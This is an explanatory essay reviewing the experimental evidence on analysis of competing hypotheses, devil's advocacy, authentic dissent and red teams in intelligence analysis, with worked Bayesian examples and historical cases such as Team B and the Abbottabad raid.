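$$P(\text{tribe}\mid\text{facts}) = \frac{P(\text{tribe}) \times P(\text{fact}_1\mid\text{tribe}) \times \dots \times P(\text{fact}_{12}\mid\text{tribe})}{\text{the same product, summed over all four tribes}}$$

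| Tribe | Base rate | Members with all twelve features, per million | Probability without base rates | Probability with base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.3 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.1 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 3.8 | 15% | 31% |

The facts alone put the Acanda first, slightly ahead of the Conda. But Zuma has six Conda for every Acanda, and this easily outweighs the small difference in fit. Someone who forgot the base rates would name a tribe that has only an 8% chance of being right. (The calculation assumes that features are independent within a tribe, so that an unemployed Conda is no more likely than any other Conda to be young. Mandel and colleagues admit that the task doesn't strictly require this, though they saw no sign that anyone assumed otherwise.)

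The tally of minuses also does badly here. If an analyst marks a feature −1 when fewer than half of a tribe share it and −2 when only 10% do, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie on −7, and the Dengo come last on −9 although they are the second most likely tribe. This is only one way to fill in the matrix, but a fairly natural one.

### How analysts did with and without ACH

Fifty British intelligence analysts on a training course, with an average of 14 months' experience, worked on the Zuma case. Mandel and colleagues randomly chose half to take ACH training first and follow its eight steps. The others used whatever approach they liked and had the training afterwards. Everyone gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each fact was.

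| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The first row shows ACH's best experimental result. The actual usefulness of a fact is how much it improves the chance of guessing the tribe correctly, and ACH users judged this far better than the control group. Comparing every fact with every hypothesis seems to show people which evidence is diagnostic, as Heuer hoped.

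Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not produce more accurate probabilities. Their average error, measured as the gap between an analyst's probability and the one from Bayes' rule, was larger than the other group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 in ACH's favor to 0.11 against it, so there was no sign of a benefit in the trial, but harm wasn't established. ACH users also didn't rank the tribes significantly better, even though the method is meant to help analysts rank hypotheses.

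Better judgment of the evidence did not lead to better conclusions in the ACH group. In the control group, analysts who rated the facts well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working across the rows focuses analysts on the evidence but leaves them with only the crude tally of minuses for combining it. They hadn't predicted this difference between the groups and want others to try to reproduce it.

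In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes also added up to far more than 100%. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. When people consider several specific possibilities in turn, they find reasons to believe each one and rate them all as too likely. When the same analysts gave probabilities for just "hostile" and "friendly", their totals were close to 100%.

In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work from this trial. About 80% of the control group had drawn up a matrix unprompted, and most of the ACH group had counted supporting evidence despite their instructions. The groups therefore worked more alike than the researchers intended, which would tend to hide any difference between them. The trial is a better test of teaching ACH to analysts than of the procedure followed exactly. The ACH group also made less use of the base rates, which is worrying but not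 surprising, since none of the eight steps mentions base rates.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Organisations can also leave analysts to work as they please and repair the numbers later. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of {0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3}. These add up to 1.2, so there is an excess of 0.2. The closest set that adds up to 1 comes from spreading the excess evenly and taking 0.05 off each figure, which gives {0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25}. "Closest" means the smallest distance

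$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2+0.05^2+0.05^2} = 0.10,$$

and this distance also serves as a measure of how incoherent the analyst was. If the subtraction would make a probability negative, it becomes zero and the other figures absorb the remainder.

This correction reduced the 50 analysts' average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped ACH users most and left almost no difference between the groups, so inflated totals explain nearly all of the ACH users' extra error. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original.

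These percentages make the analysts look more accurate than they were. Mandel and colleagues also generated random answers, and correcting those reduced their error from 0.33 to 0.21. Averaging the corrected random answers lowered the error further, by about as much as averaging did for the real ones, because the average of many such answers is close to 25% for every tribe, which is a decent guess in this case. Answering 25% for all four tribes without reading the case would give an error of about 0.13, slightly lower than the typical analyst's error even after correction.

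But the analysts did know something. Their combined error of 0.09 was lower than the error from guessing 25%, and averaging their answers steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, while averaging random answers did not.

The correction also requires a complete list of hypotheses. Zuma has only four tribes, but a list of explanations for Saddam's motives may omit the true one. Forcing the probabilities of the listed explanations to add up to 100% would then make each look too likely. A "something else" category would help, although analysts would have to guess its probability.

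### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer was more concerned with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, than with bad arithmetic. Some evidence suggests that real analysts have this bias. In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave US Army analysts three batches of reports about an enemy's likely route of attack. Each batch supported the two leading routes equally, and most of the reports were neutral. The analysts' confidence in their first choice still tended to rise, and they gave less weight to reports that contradicted it.

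*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH helps, using the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that the gun captain planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established which is right. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage and contained nothing against any explanation. Later rounds added contrary evidence, and by the end the researchers considered friction the best supported.

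Participants gave more weight to evidence that confirmed their current view, but their views did not affect whether they saw an item as confirming or contradicting a hypothesis. ACH reduced the bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. That counts against a technique meant for professionals, but the result is uncertain because the study was small. Only 24 people took part, half of them with experience, which leaves about six for each combination of experience and method. ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, when they had already made up their minds. This difference in timing could explain some of ACH's apparent benefit.

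The experiment appeared in a journal in 2008, with Lehner, a member of the same team, as lead author. Later trials have not produced better results for ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports Whitesmith's 2019 finding that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. In another experiment, 191 law students chose which questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Whether or not they had learned ACH, they preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of those who had learned the technique said they had used the matrix.

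Analysts may have less of this bias than Heuer feared. In a more recent study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between two hypotheses using matrices that psychologists had filled in beforehand. The psychologists arranged the entries so that people would choose differently depending on whether they counted only supporting evidence, counted only contrary evidence or weighed both. About 66% weighed both, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as the ACH tally requires. Nearly everyone who weighed both also responded when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did, but that group had only about nine people.

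These findings are compatible with those from the USS Iowa case, where the bias appeared when people decided how much an item counts. People given a matrix that somebody else has filled in skip that step. An analyst could combine ready-made ratings fairly and still produce biased ratings of her own.

The layout may matter as well. The same psychologists gave 161 staff and students at a British university either an ACH matrix, a sideways version with hypotheses in the rows and evidence in the columns, or ordinary text. Most people with the sideways version avoided relying on support alone, unlike most people in the other two groups. Perhaps reading along a row makes it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis. The result comes from a single task with two hypotheses, but turning the matrix is easy and seems worth testing again.

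### Uncertain evidence and noise

In Zuma every fact was true and came with a percentage. Karvetski and Mandel used a task closer to police or intelligence work. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge six cases in which a suspect had painted graffiti and was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants with reliability ratings.

Participants first said how they understood terms such as "likely" and "completely reliable", which let the researchers calculate what each person ought to conclude by his or her own lights. Suppose the background check makes it "likely" that the suspect is a street artist, and a participant takes this to mean 75%, or odds of three to one. A weak informant agrees, and the participant thinks such informants are right 55% of the time. An excellent informant, right 95% of the time, says the suspect belongs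 to a gang. The odds that he is a street artist are then

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.19,$$

which is a probability of about 16%.

ACH users scored the same evidence with a version of the matrix modelled on existing software, in which inconsistent evidence counts more heavily against a hypothesis if it is credible and relevant. In an example from the instructions, the background check and the weak informant together count 2.5 points against the gang hypothesis, and the excellent informant counts 4 points against the street-artist hypothesis. The gang hypothesis therefore scores better with this method too, which shows that a weighted tally can give a sensible answer.

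Even so, ACH did not improve performance on any of the study's tests of coherence. With or without it, participants' probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 100% and stayed much too close to 50–50. ACH users also counted a source's claim in favour of the hypothesis it mentioned even when they thought the source was no better than a coin toss. They gave such claims about a third of the weight they gave to claims from a source they considered certain.

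The cases came in pairs that were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers to both. The answers of ACH users differed by 22 percentage points on average, and those of the control group by 18. This gap between the groups is small and borderline statistically significant, but it matters because advocates expect structure to make judgments more consistent. Structured techniques might instead make judgments less consistent, because each extra step is another place where people can interpret an instruction differently. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock call the intelligence community's failure to consider this possibility "noise neglect."

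It is easy to see how this happens with ACH. Suppose three analysts have the same five items of evidence. They agree that all five count mildly against hypothesis A, and that three of the five also count against hypothesis B, more strongly than they do against A. All of them give A five scores of −1, for a total of −5. Their totals for B depend on how readily they use −2:

| Analyst | Scores against B | Total for B | ACH favours |
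|---|---|---|---|
| X, who uses −2 readily | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | A |
| Y | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | Neither |
| Z, who rarely uses −2 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | B |

Mandel and colleagues devised this example to show how people who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. A clear definition of −2 would prevent this, but the standard instructions don't include one.

Analysts can also count related evidence twice. If a source favours one explanation by three to one, and a second report merely repeats that source, the two together still favour it by three to one. An analyst who enters them as separate rows treats the evidence as nine to one. In an experiment published in 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and that making the overlap more obvious strengthened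 this tendency. The participants' probabilities were also less coherent after they used ACH than before.

Another objection, from Chang and Tetlock in 2016, is that a technique aimed at one bias may push people into the opposite one. An analyst who has learned to distrust supporting evidence might reject a correct hypothesis because of one bad report. The ACH tally carries this risk because it leaves out all supporting evidence.

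### Fixed steps or flexible tools

The fault may lie in making everyone follow the same sequence. Researchers funded by the US intelligence community explored this idea with TRACE, a web application that supports reasoning without requiring a set order of steps. In an experiment reported in 2021, they recruited American graduates online and compared TRACE with a fixed-order technique and with no technique. TRACE users produced better reasoning than either of the other groups.

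This result is encouraging for people who design software for analysts, but it is limited evidence about ACH. The fixed-order technique lacked two of ACH's main features, since it had no matrix and allowed supporting evidence to count. The outcome measured was the quality of written reasoning, and the research on rating scales suggests that an aid can improve a written argument without making its conclusion more accurate. Testing TRACE on the Zuma case would be useful because that case has an answer to compare with.

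### Why reviewers disagree

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reached a much more favourable verdict. He reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies on twelve structured techniques and found "moderate to strong evidence" for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article he wrote that the evidence for ACH was highly credible. Mandel and colleagues called this conclusion unwarranted because the studies were small, often had no proper control group and hardly ever measured accuracy.

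Two later reviews, from 2023 and 2024, support the critics. One agreed with Coulthart about brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH. The other covered only ACH. It found seven articles describing six experiments and concluded that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it. It acknowledged that parts of the procedure might help, but advised agencies not to require analysts to learn or use ACH.

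Most of the disagreement probably arises because five of the six experiments appeared after Coulthart finished his dissertation. A weakness of the newer evidence is that one overlapping group of researchers ran three of the six experiments, and one of those researchers also co-wrote the harshest review. That is no reason to dismiss the results, since Whitesmith and the experimenters who worked with law students found no benefit either. But a trial by people who expect ACH to work would be welcome.

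Coulthart's findings also support the standard procedure less than his verdict implies. He concluded that weighting the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his own experiment with 21 students suggested the same. If he is right, analysts should keep the matrix but stop counting only the evidence against each hypothesis.

In his survey of 80 analysts at one agency, one in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had been trained in them and those who thought them valuable were more likely to use them, but time pressure made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the complaint in RAND's interviews that analysts lack the time for these techniques.

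### What practitioners say the technique is for

Practitioners reply that the experiments measure the wrong thing, because structured techniques are meant to provide insight and make reasoning transparent, not to calculate probabilities. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy is a poor test of ACH and that the quality of the analysis is a better one. In his view, the procedure is useful if it leads an analyst to consider something she would otherwise have overlooked, and the finished matrix gives colleagues an audit trail.

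This argument has some merit. The much better usefulness ratings in the Zuma trial reflect a kind of insight, and an analyst could benefit from it without putting a number on any hypothesis. The record has some value too. If analysts X and Z compare their matrices, they can see at once that they differ over three cells in one column. A −2 doesn't include the reason for it, so they would have to talk to each other to find out why they differ, but they would know which cells to discuss.

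Advocates have also made stronger claims. Heuer's chapter describes ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and the US government's primer says it has proved highly effective with large amounts of data. Officials who read that one hypothesis is more likely than another will want to know whether the ranking is accurate. If practitioners give up the claim to accuracy, they should say so in the training and stop presenting the tally as a guide to which hypothesis is most likely.

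They also object that real cases are nothing like Zuma, which has four tidy hypotheses and exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. This answer is convincing only for the steps in which analysts score and combine evidence, since those can hardly get easier when the evidence is vague. The researchers supplied both the hypotheses and the evidence, so ACH users had no chance to benefit from thinking of an explanation others had missed or noticing that an expected report had never arrived. Those parts of the procedure are the most likely to give insight, and the trials provide very little evidence about them.

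In the trial by Mandel and colleagues, the control group used intuition and homemade matrices and did at least as well as the group trained in the structured technique. This weakens the last defence of the technique, that agencies can't just leave analysts to their intuition. Mandel and colleagues often met this attitude among professionals, along with the belief that a structured technique can at worst do no harm. Agencies could also teach other methods. In a 2015 study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis to which they had just given the higher probability. That rose to 83% after brief training in Bayesian reasoning, in which they learned to break a population down into groups, much as in the example of the 2,000 inhabitants of Zuma.

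## Arguing against the preferred view

A group can also look for weaknesses in its thinking by having someone argue against its preferred view. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns one person to do this, whether or not she believes her own objections. The technique has done better in experiments than ACH. The main dispute is whether an assigned critic helps as much as someone who really disagrees.

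The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having an official argue against proposed saints. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa, it heard instead from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who has studied dissent, tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it examined the evidence more carefully because of him.

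### Three ways to oppose a plan

Suppose that in 2002 four advisers are about to recommend tighter sanctions on Iraq until Saddam Hussein gives up his chemical weapons.

With devil's advocacy, they would go through these steps:

1. The group writes down the plan, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it.
2. One adviser attacks it. How recent is the evidence of stockpiles? If Saddam has none, what could he hand over to get the sanctions lifted?
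3. The others answer her, then keep the plan, change it or drop it.

She doesn't have to suggest anything better. As Cosier points out, this is the fundamental difference from dialectical inquiry, which requires a rival course of action:

1. The group lists the assumptions behind the plan, such as that Saddam has weapons and would trade them for an end to sanctions.
2. Two of the advisers reverse the assumptions. Perhaps he has destroyed his weapons and is afraid to let his neighbours know.
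3. They use the same intelligence to build the best plan for that situation, which might be longer inspections and a guarantee against attack.
4. The two pairs debate, and the whole group decides which assumptions to believe and what to recommend. This may be neither of the original plans.

Authentic dissent follows no set procedure. For example, an adviser who thinks Saddam has disarmed says so, and keeps saying so when the others object. An organisation can make such dissent more likely by putting people who disagree in the same group, but it can't order someone to hold an opinion.

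Devil's advocacy is supposed to expose weak assumptions and make the group less confident. Dialectical inquiry is also meant to do both, and to show that the same facts can support an opposite plan. Authentic dissent might also bring out more information, because an adviser who doubts that the stockpiles exist has a reason to mention the awkward report that her colleagues left out.

### Critics compared with experts and consensus

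Many of the early experiments compared these techniques with an "expert" approach, in which staff specialists draw up a plan for decision makers to work from. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical material on paper or on videotape, then recommended strategies for a company. In experiments like this, the devil's advocate is a document or a film, so participants cannot debate with it.

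*Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) measured how well people made predictions. Much of the research comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry asked people to learn to predict a number from several imperfect clues, such as a company's sales from its prices and advertising. Researchers can score such predictions exactly, but making them is only a small part of choosing a strategy. Schweiger questioned whether these experiments had represented the techniques properly, and found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results.

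The findings conflicted, and reviewers disagreed about what they showed. Schwenk (1989) tried to resolve the dispute by combining the results statistically in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies.

Suppose, for example, that five experiments each compare 20 people who read a critique with 20 who don't. Each finds an effect size of 0.4, meaning that the two averages differ by 0.4 times the spread within the groups. The standard error of each result is about $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.32$, so none of the five is statistically significant, and a reviewer who counts significant results will report that the technique failed every time. Combined, the experiments have 100 people on each side. The standard error falls to about $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$, and the same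 effect of 0.4 is statistically significant.

Schwenk published another meta-analysis in 1990, which *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites for the conclusion that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both raise the quality of group decisions. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) also reports that, in earlier research, both techniques had improved group performance over expert-based approaches. In that paper's experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a business case and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

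It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer over their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers who used dialectical inquiry in a business game ended up in a better long-term position and were more satisfied.

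Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that dialectical inquiry did well in case studies of organisations, while devil's advocacy did better in experiments. The case studies mostly involved practising managers with a leader in charge, whereas most of the experimental groups were students. Dialectical inquiry involves building a rival plan, which may be more useful to people who know the business. But case studies rarely include a comparable group that didn't use the technique, so they are weaker evidence that it works.

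In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had groups of fast-rising middle managers work on strategic decisions in a laboratory, using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups, with no difference in quality between the two. Their members also said they had re-examined their own assumptions and recommendations more, but they accepted the group's decision less.

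Nobody can look up the right strategy for a company in a teaching case, so a study like this depends on judges' opinions. The reports of re-examined assumptions are even weaker evidence because they are self-reports. Someone who has just been through a criticism session may well say she reconsidered her views because that was obviously the session's purpose.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists can avoid relying on judges by giving groups a problem with a known best answer. In one such problem, called a hidden profile, they split the facts among the members so that each person's share points to the wrong option, and only pooling the facts reveals the right one. This is common in intelligence work, where the specialist on Iraqi chemistry and the specialist on Saddam's family may each know something that would change the other's mind.

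The experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues shows how to build one. Three students have to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten good or bad attributes.

| | Candidate C | Each of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Facts that all three members know | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 0 bad |
| Facts that only one member knows | 6 good, 0 bad | 0 good, 6 bad |
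| What each member sees beforehand | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

C is clearly the best candidate but looks the worst to each member, who has only some of the facts. In a pretest, 87% of people given all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of people given one member's share.

Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Groups often negotiate over the preferences they arrived with instead of going through the facts. When they do discuss facts, they tend to mention the ones everybody already knows. Suppose each member of a group of three has a 40% chance of bringing up any fact she knows. A fact known to one member then has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, chance. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice.

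The researchers formed three-person groups based on which candidate each member preferred before the discussion. When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose C, the correct one. When members disagreed but all favoured wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When members disagreed and one favoured C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose C.

The 26% is the most interesting figure because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. Disagreement seems to have helped by making people talk more. Groups with dissent discussed the case for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts. They compared preferences and chose the candidate they all favored.

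The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and people were not assigned to groups completely at random. In Stasser and Titus's original hidden-profile experiment, published in 1985, groups given conflicting information did no better than the others (12% correct against 24%). But the conflicting information had not reliably made people disagree, so this was a weak test of dissent.

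Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested assigned opposition on this kind of problem. Groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more affective conflict (personal friction rather than disagreement about the task), which the researchers warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. The researchers expect a smaller benefit when the hidden profile is stronger. That seems plausible, because an advocate who has only her own share of the facts can attack the favourite without knowing that C is better.

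### Does the critic have to mean it?

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them. In an experiment she began in 1998 with graduate students at Berkeley, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injury, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". All participants favoured less than $150,000.

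Each participant believed she was reading the other members' arguments, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups everybody agreed with her. In others, one member argued for high compensation, supposedly either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same either way. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case.

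People who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly than people who faced a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate group listed more thoughts supporting their original position, and Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right all along.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when the group knows what she believes. A confederate typed the same comments in every condition over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. She was presented as either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown, opposed to her role, or the same as it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy,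 which did not differ from one another.

The comparison between a sincere dissenter and an advocate known to believe every word is notable because they differed only in that the advocate had been assigned the role. Nemeth explains that people cannot change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they treat the exchange as an exercise. Playing the part also takes no courage. If Nemeth is right, users may likewise discount an AI critic because they know someone assigned it the role.

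Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either agreed beforehand or split two to one. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at stopping groups from mainly seeking information that supported the option they already favoured. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because a group that is sure of its answer sees little reason to look for contrary evidence, and an objection that nobody believes may not make it less sure.

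### How both sets of results can hold

Schweiger's and Waddell's teams compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth's team was mainly interested in comparing an assigned critic with a sincere one. If judges rated the average plan 5 out of 10 after an ordinary discussion, 6 after devil's advocacy and 7 after a sincere challenge, devil's advocacy would improve decisions but still be a poor substitute for real dissent.

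Nemeth's finding about defensive thoughts does not rule out better decisions, because her experiments measured thoughts and suggested solutions rather than the quality of decisions. People who have to answer an objection will come up with arguments for their own side, but they may still correct the weakness it revealed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better ones. Finally, Nemeth compares the advocate's effect with a sincere dissenter's, which leaves open whether participants would have been any less one-sided with no critic at all.

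The settings also differed. Nemeth's participants read prewritten messages, while the managers worked in groups. The script was a good way to isolate the effect of sincerity, but in a real meeting a sincere dissenter would probably also know more, argue better and keep objecting after her turn was over. Devil's advocacy gives a meeting both a critic and an agenda, in which the group has to set out its plan, listen to objections and respond. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this structure could be responsible for some of the benefit. Researchers could test this by giving some groups the same agenda without assigning anyone to oppose the plan.

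The 2002 experiment on information search is the hardest for supporters of devil's advocacy to explain away, because it tested both sincere and assigned dissent on the same task with people from real organisations. The evidence as a whole suggests that sincere dissent is better than assigned dissent and that assigned dissent is better than none. Support for assigned dissent over none comes mainly from judgments of quality and one hidden-profile trial.

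Organisations can sometimes combine real dissent with an assigned devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. This tendency weakened over a series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps members of a real minority feel freer to keep arguing when someone has been formally assigned to dissent. But quitting sooner is an improvement only if the money would do more good elsewhere, and the researchers discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

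### When to appoint a critic, and when it has become a ritual

American intelligence officials debated these questions in the 1970s, before most of the experiments. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff for a regular way to challenge the consensus after they had failed to foresee that war. They spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed senior managers, who largely disliked the idea. One complaint, which anticipated Nemeth's work, was that the advocate drifts towards more and more extreme positions because everyone knows she is playing a role. Another official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting view that the analysts had no reason to believe.

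George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, objected that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are. If a group's plan is right nine times out of ten, a critic who is equally persuasive every time will have nine chances to spoil a good plan for each chance to stop a bad one. Richard Shryock, who had led several reviews of intelligence failures, suggested that the critic should have the more modest purpose of reminding analysts what they might have overlooked, and that her objections need not go to policymakers as a rival assessment.

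In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson offered Colby a compromise. Officials would normally appoint an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, made clearly controversial judgments, or could do great damage if wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who stayed with the paper throughout and sought out other dissenters. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the proposal. Agencies later set up standing units for this kind of work.

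Wilson's conditions fit the experiments fairly well. An advocate who seeks out real dissenters may supply some of the sincerity her own role lacks. If someone in the group already disagrees, the chair should probably hear from that person before assigning the role to anyone. An assigned critic helps most in a group that agrees too easily, and one of Colby's deputies had proposed using one for estimates that passed unanimously year after year. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising ideas constructively. The managers Schweiger and colleagues studied made better decisions, reacted more favourably and took less time as they gained experience, so a first attempt may make the technique look worse than it is.

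The main drawbacks of arguing against the preferred view are lost time, friction and weaker commitment to the result. These matter less to an analyst choosing between explanations than to a team that has to carry out a plan together. They probably outweigh the benefit for a routine paper due the same afternoon.

An organisation may also keep running the exercise after it has stopped having any effect. The 1974 study observed that the kinds of challenge managers found most acceptable were generally those least likely to have a real effect. An organisation can check for this by having people write down their preferred option, main assumptions and confidence before and after the critic speaks. A single challenge that changes nothing is weak evidence of a problem, because the plan may have been sound. But if one plan in five has a flaw that a serious critic would find and the group would fix,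 the chance that 20 challenges in a row would leave every plan unchanged is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. After a run like that, the organisation should find out whether its critics see the evidence, and whether they see it before everyone has made up their minds.

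## Red teams, premortems and scenarios

A devil's advocate usually belongs to the group she is criticising. An organisation can also give the job to a red team, a separate group that challenges a judgment or plan, often by looking at it as an adversary would. AI developers use "red teaming" more narrowly, to mean probing a model for harmful behaviour. Planners can also challenge their own plan by holding a premortem, in which they assume the plan has failed and explain why, or by writing scenarios, which describe several different futures. A few experiments have tested premortems and scenarios, but the evidence on red teams is mostly anecdotal.

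### Setting up a red team

Whoever sets up a red team has to decide how independent it will be. Members who work for the manager whose papers they criticise may hold back. Outsiders have less to fear, but they usually know less about the subject, and a manager who picks them for their known opinions largely determines the findings.

The red team also needs access to the evidence, because analysts can easily dismiss critics who haven't seen the secret reports. But critics who start with the analysts' draft may absorb its assumptions, so it makes sense to show them the evidence before the draft.

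Analysts have to be required to answer the red team's criticism, or they can ignore it without consequence. The team also needs to report late enough that there is substantial work to criticise, but before the people making the decision have made up their minds.

### Team B and the Soviet Union

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let outside experts compete with government analysts on the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The president's board of intelligence advisers had pressed for this because some members thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. Bush's predecessor, William Colby, had rejected the idea. Three outside panels covered air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

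Team B had full access to the secret evidence, and its members argued their case to the analysts in person while the estimate was still in draft. But nearly all of Team B's members already believed that the government was underestimating the Soviet threat. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. They also accused the analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, an error Heuer warned about.

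The accusation was reasonable, but some of Team B's own reasoning was worse than what it criticised. Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had a way of detecting submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system was already in use. If finding a system and failing to find one both count as signs that it exists, the search has no diagnostic value. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about half that.

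The official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, though participants disagree about how much Team B influenced it. The findings leaked, and opponents of arms control used them. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the choice of Team B's members, who represented only one side of the debate. The CIA later concluded that its estimates from 1974 onwards had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. So on Soviet forces, which were a puzzle, the red team pushed analysts further towards an error they were already making. Soviet intentions were closer to a mystery, and historians still argue about them.

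### The compound in Abbottabad

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A tall man walked around the courtyard but never left the compound. Nobody had a picture of his face, and the CIA did not know whether he was Osama bin Laden.

Officials gave President Obama very different probabilities that bin Laden was in the compound. The CIA officer leading the hunt put it at about 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at 60%. Shortly before the raid, a small red team that included analysts from the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the case, and its lowest estimate was about 40%. Published accounts differ slightly over the figures. Obama later said he had put the chance at about 50%. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

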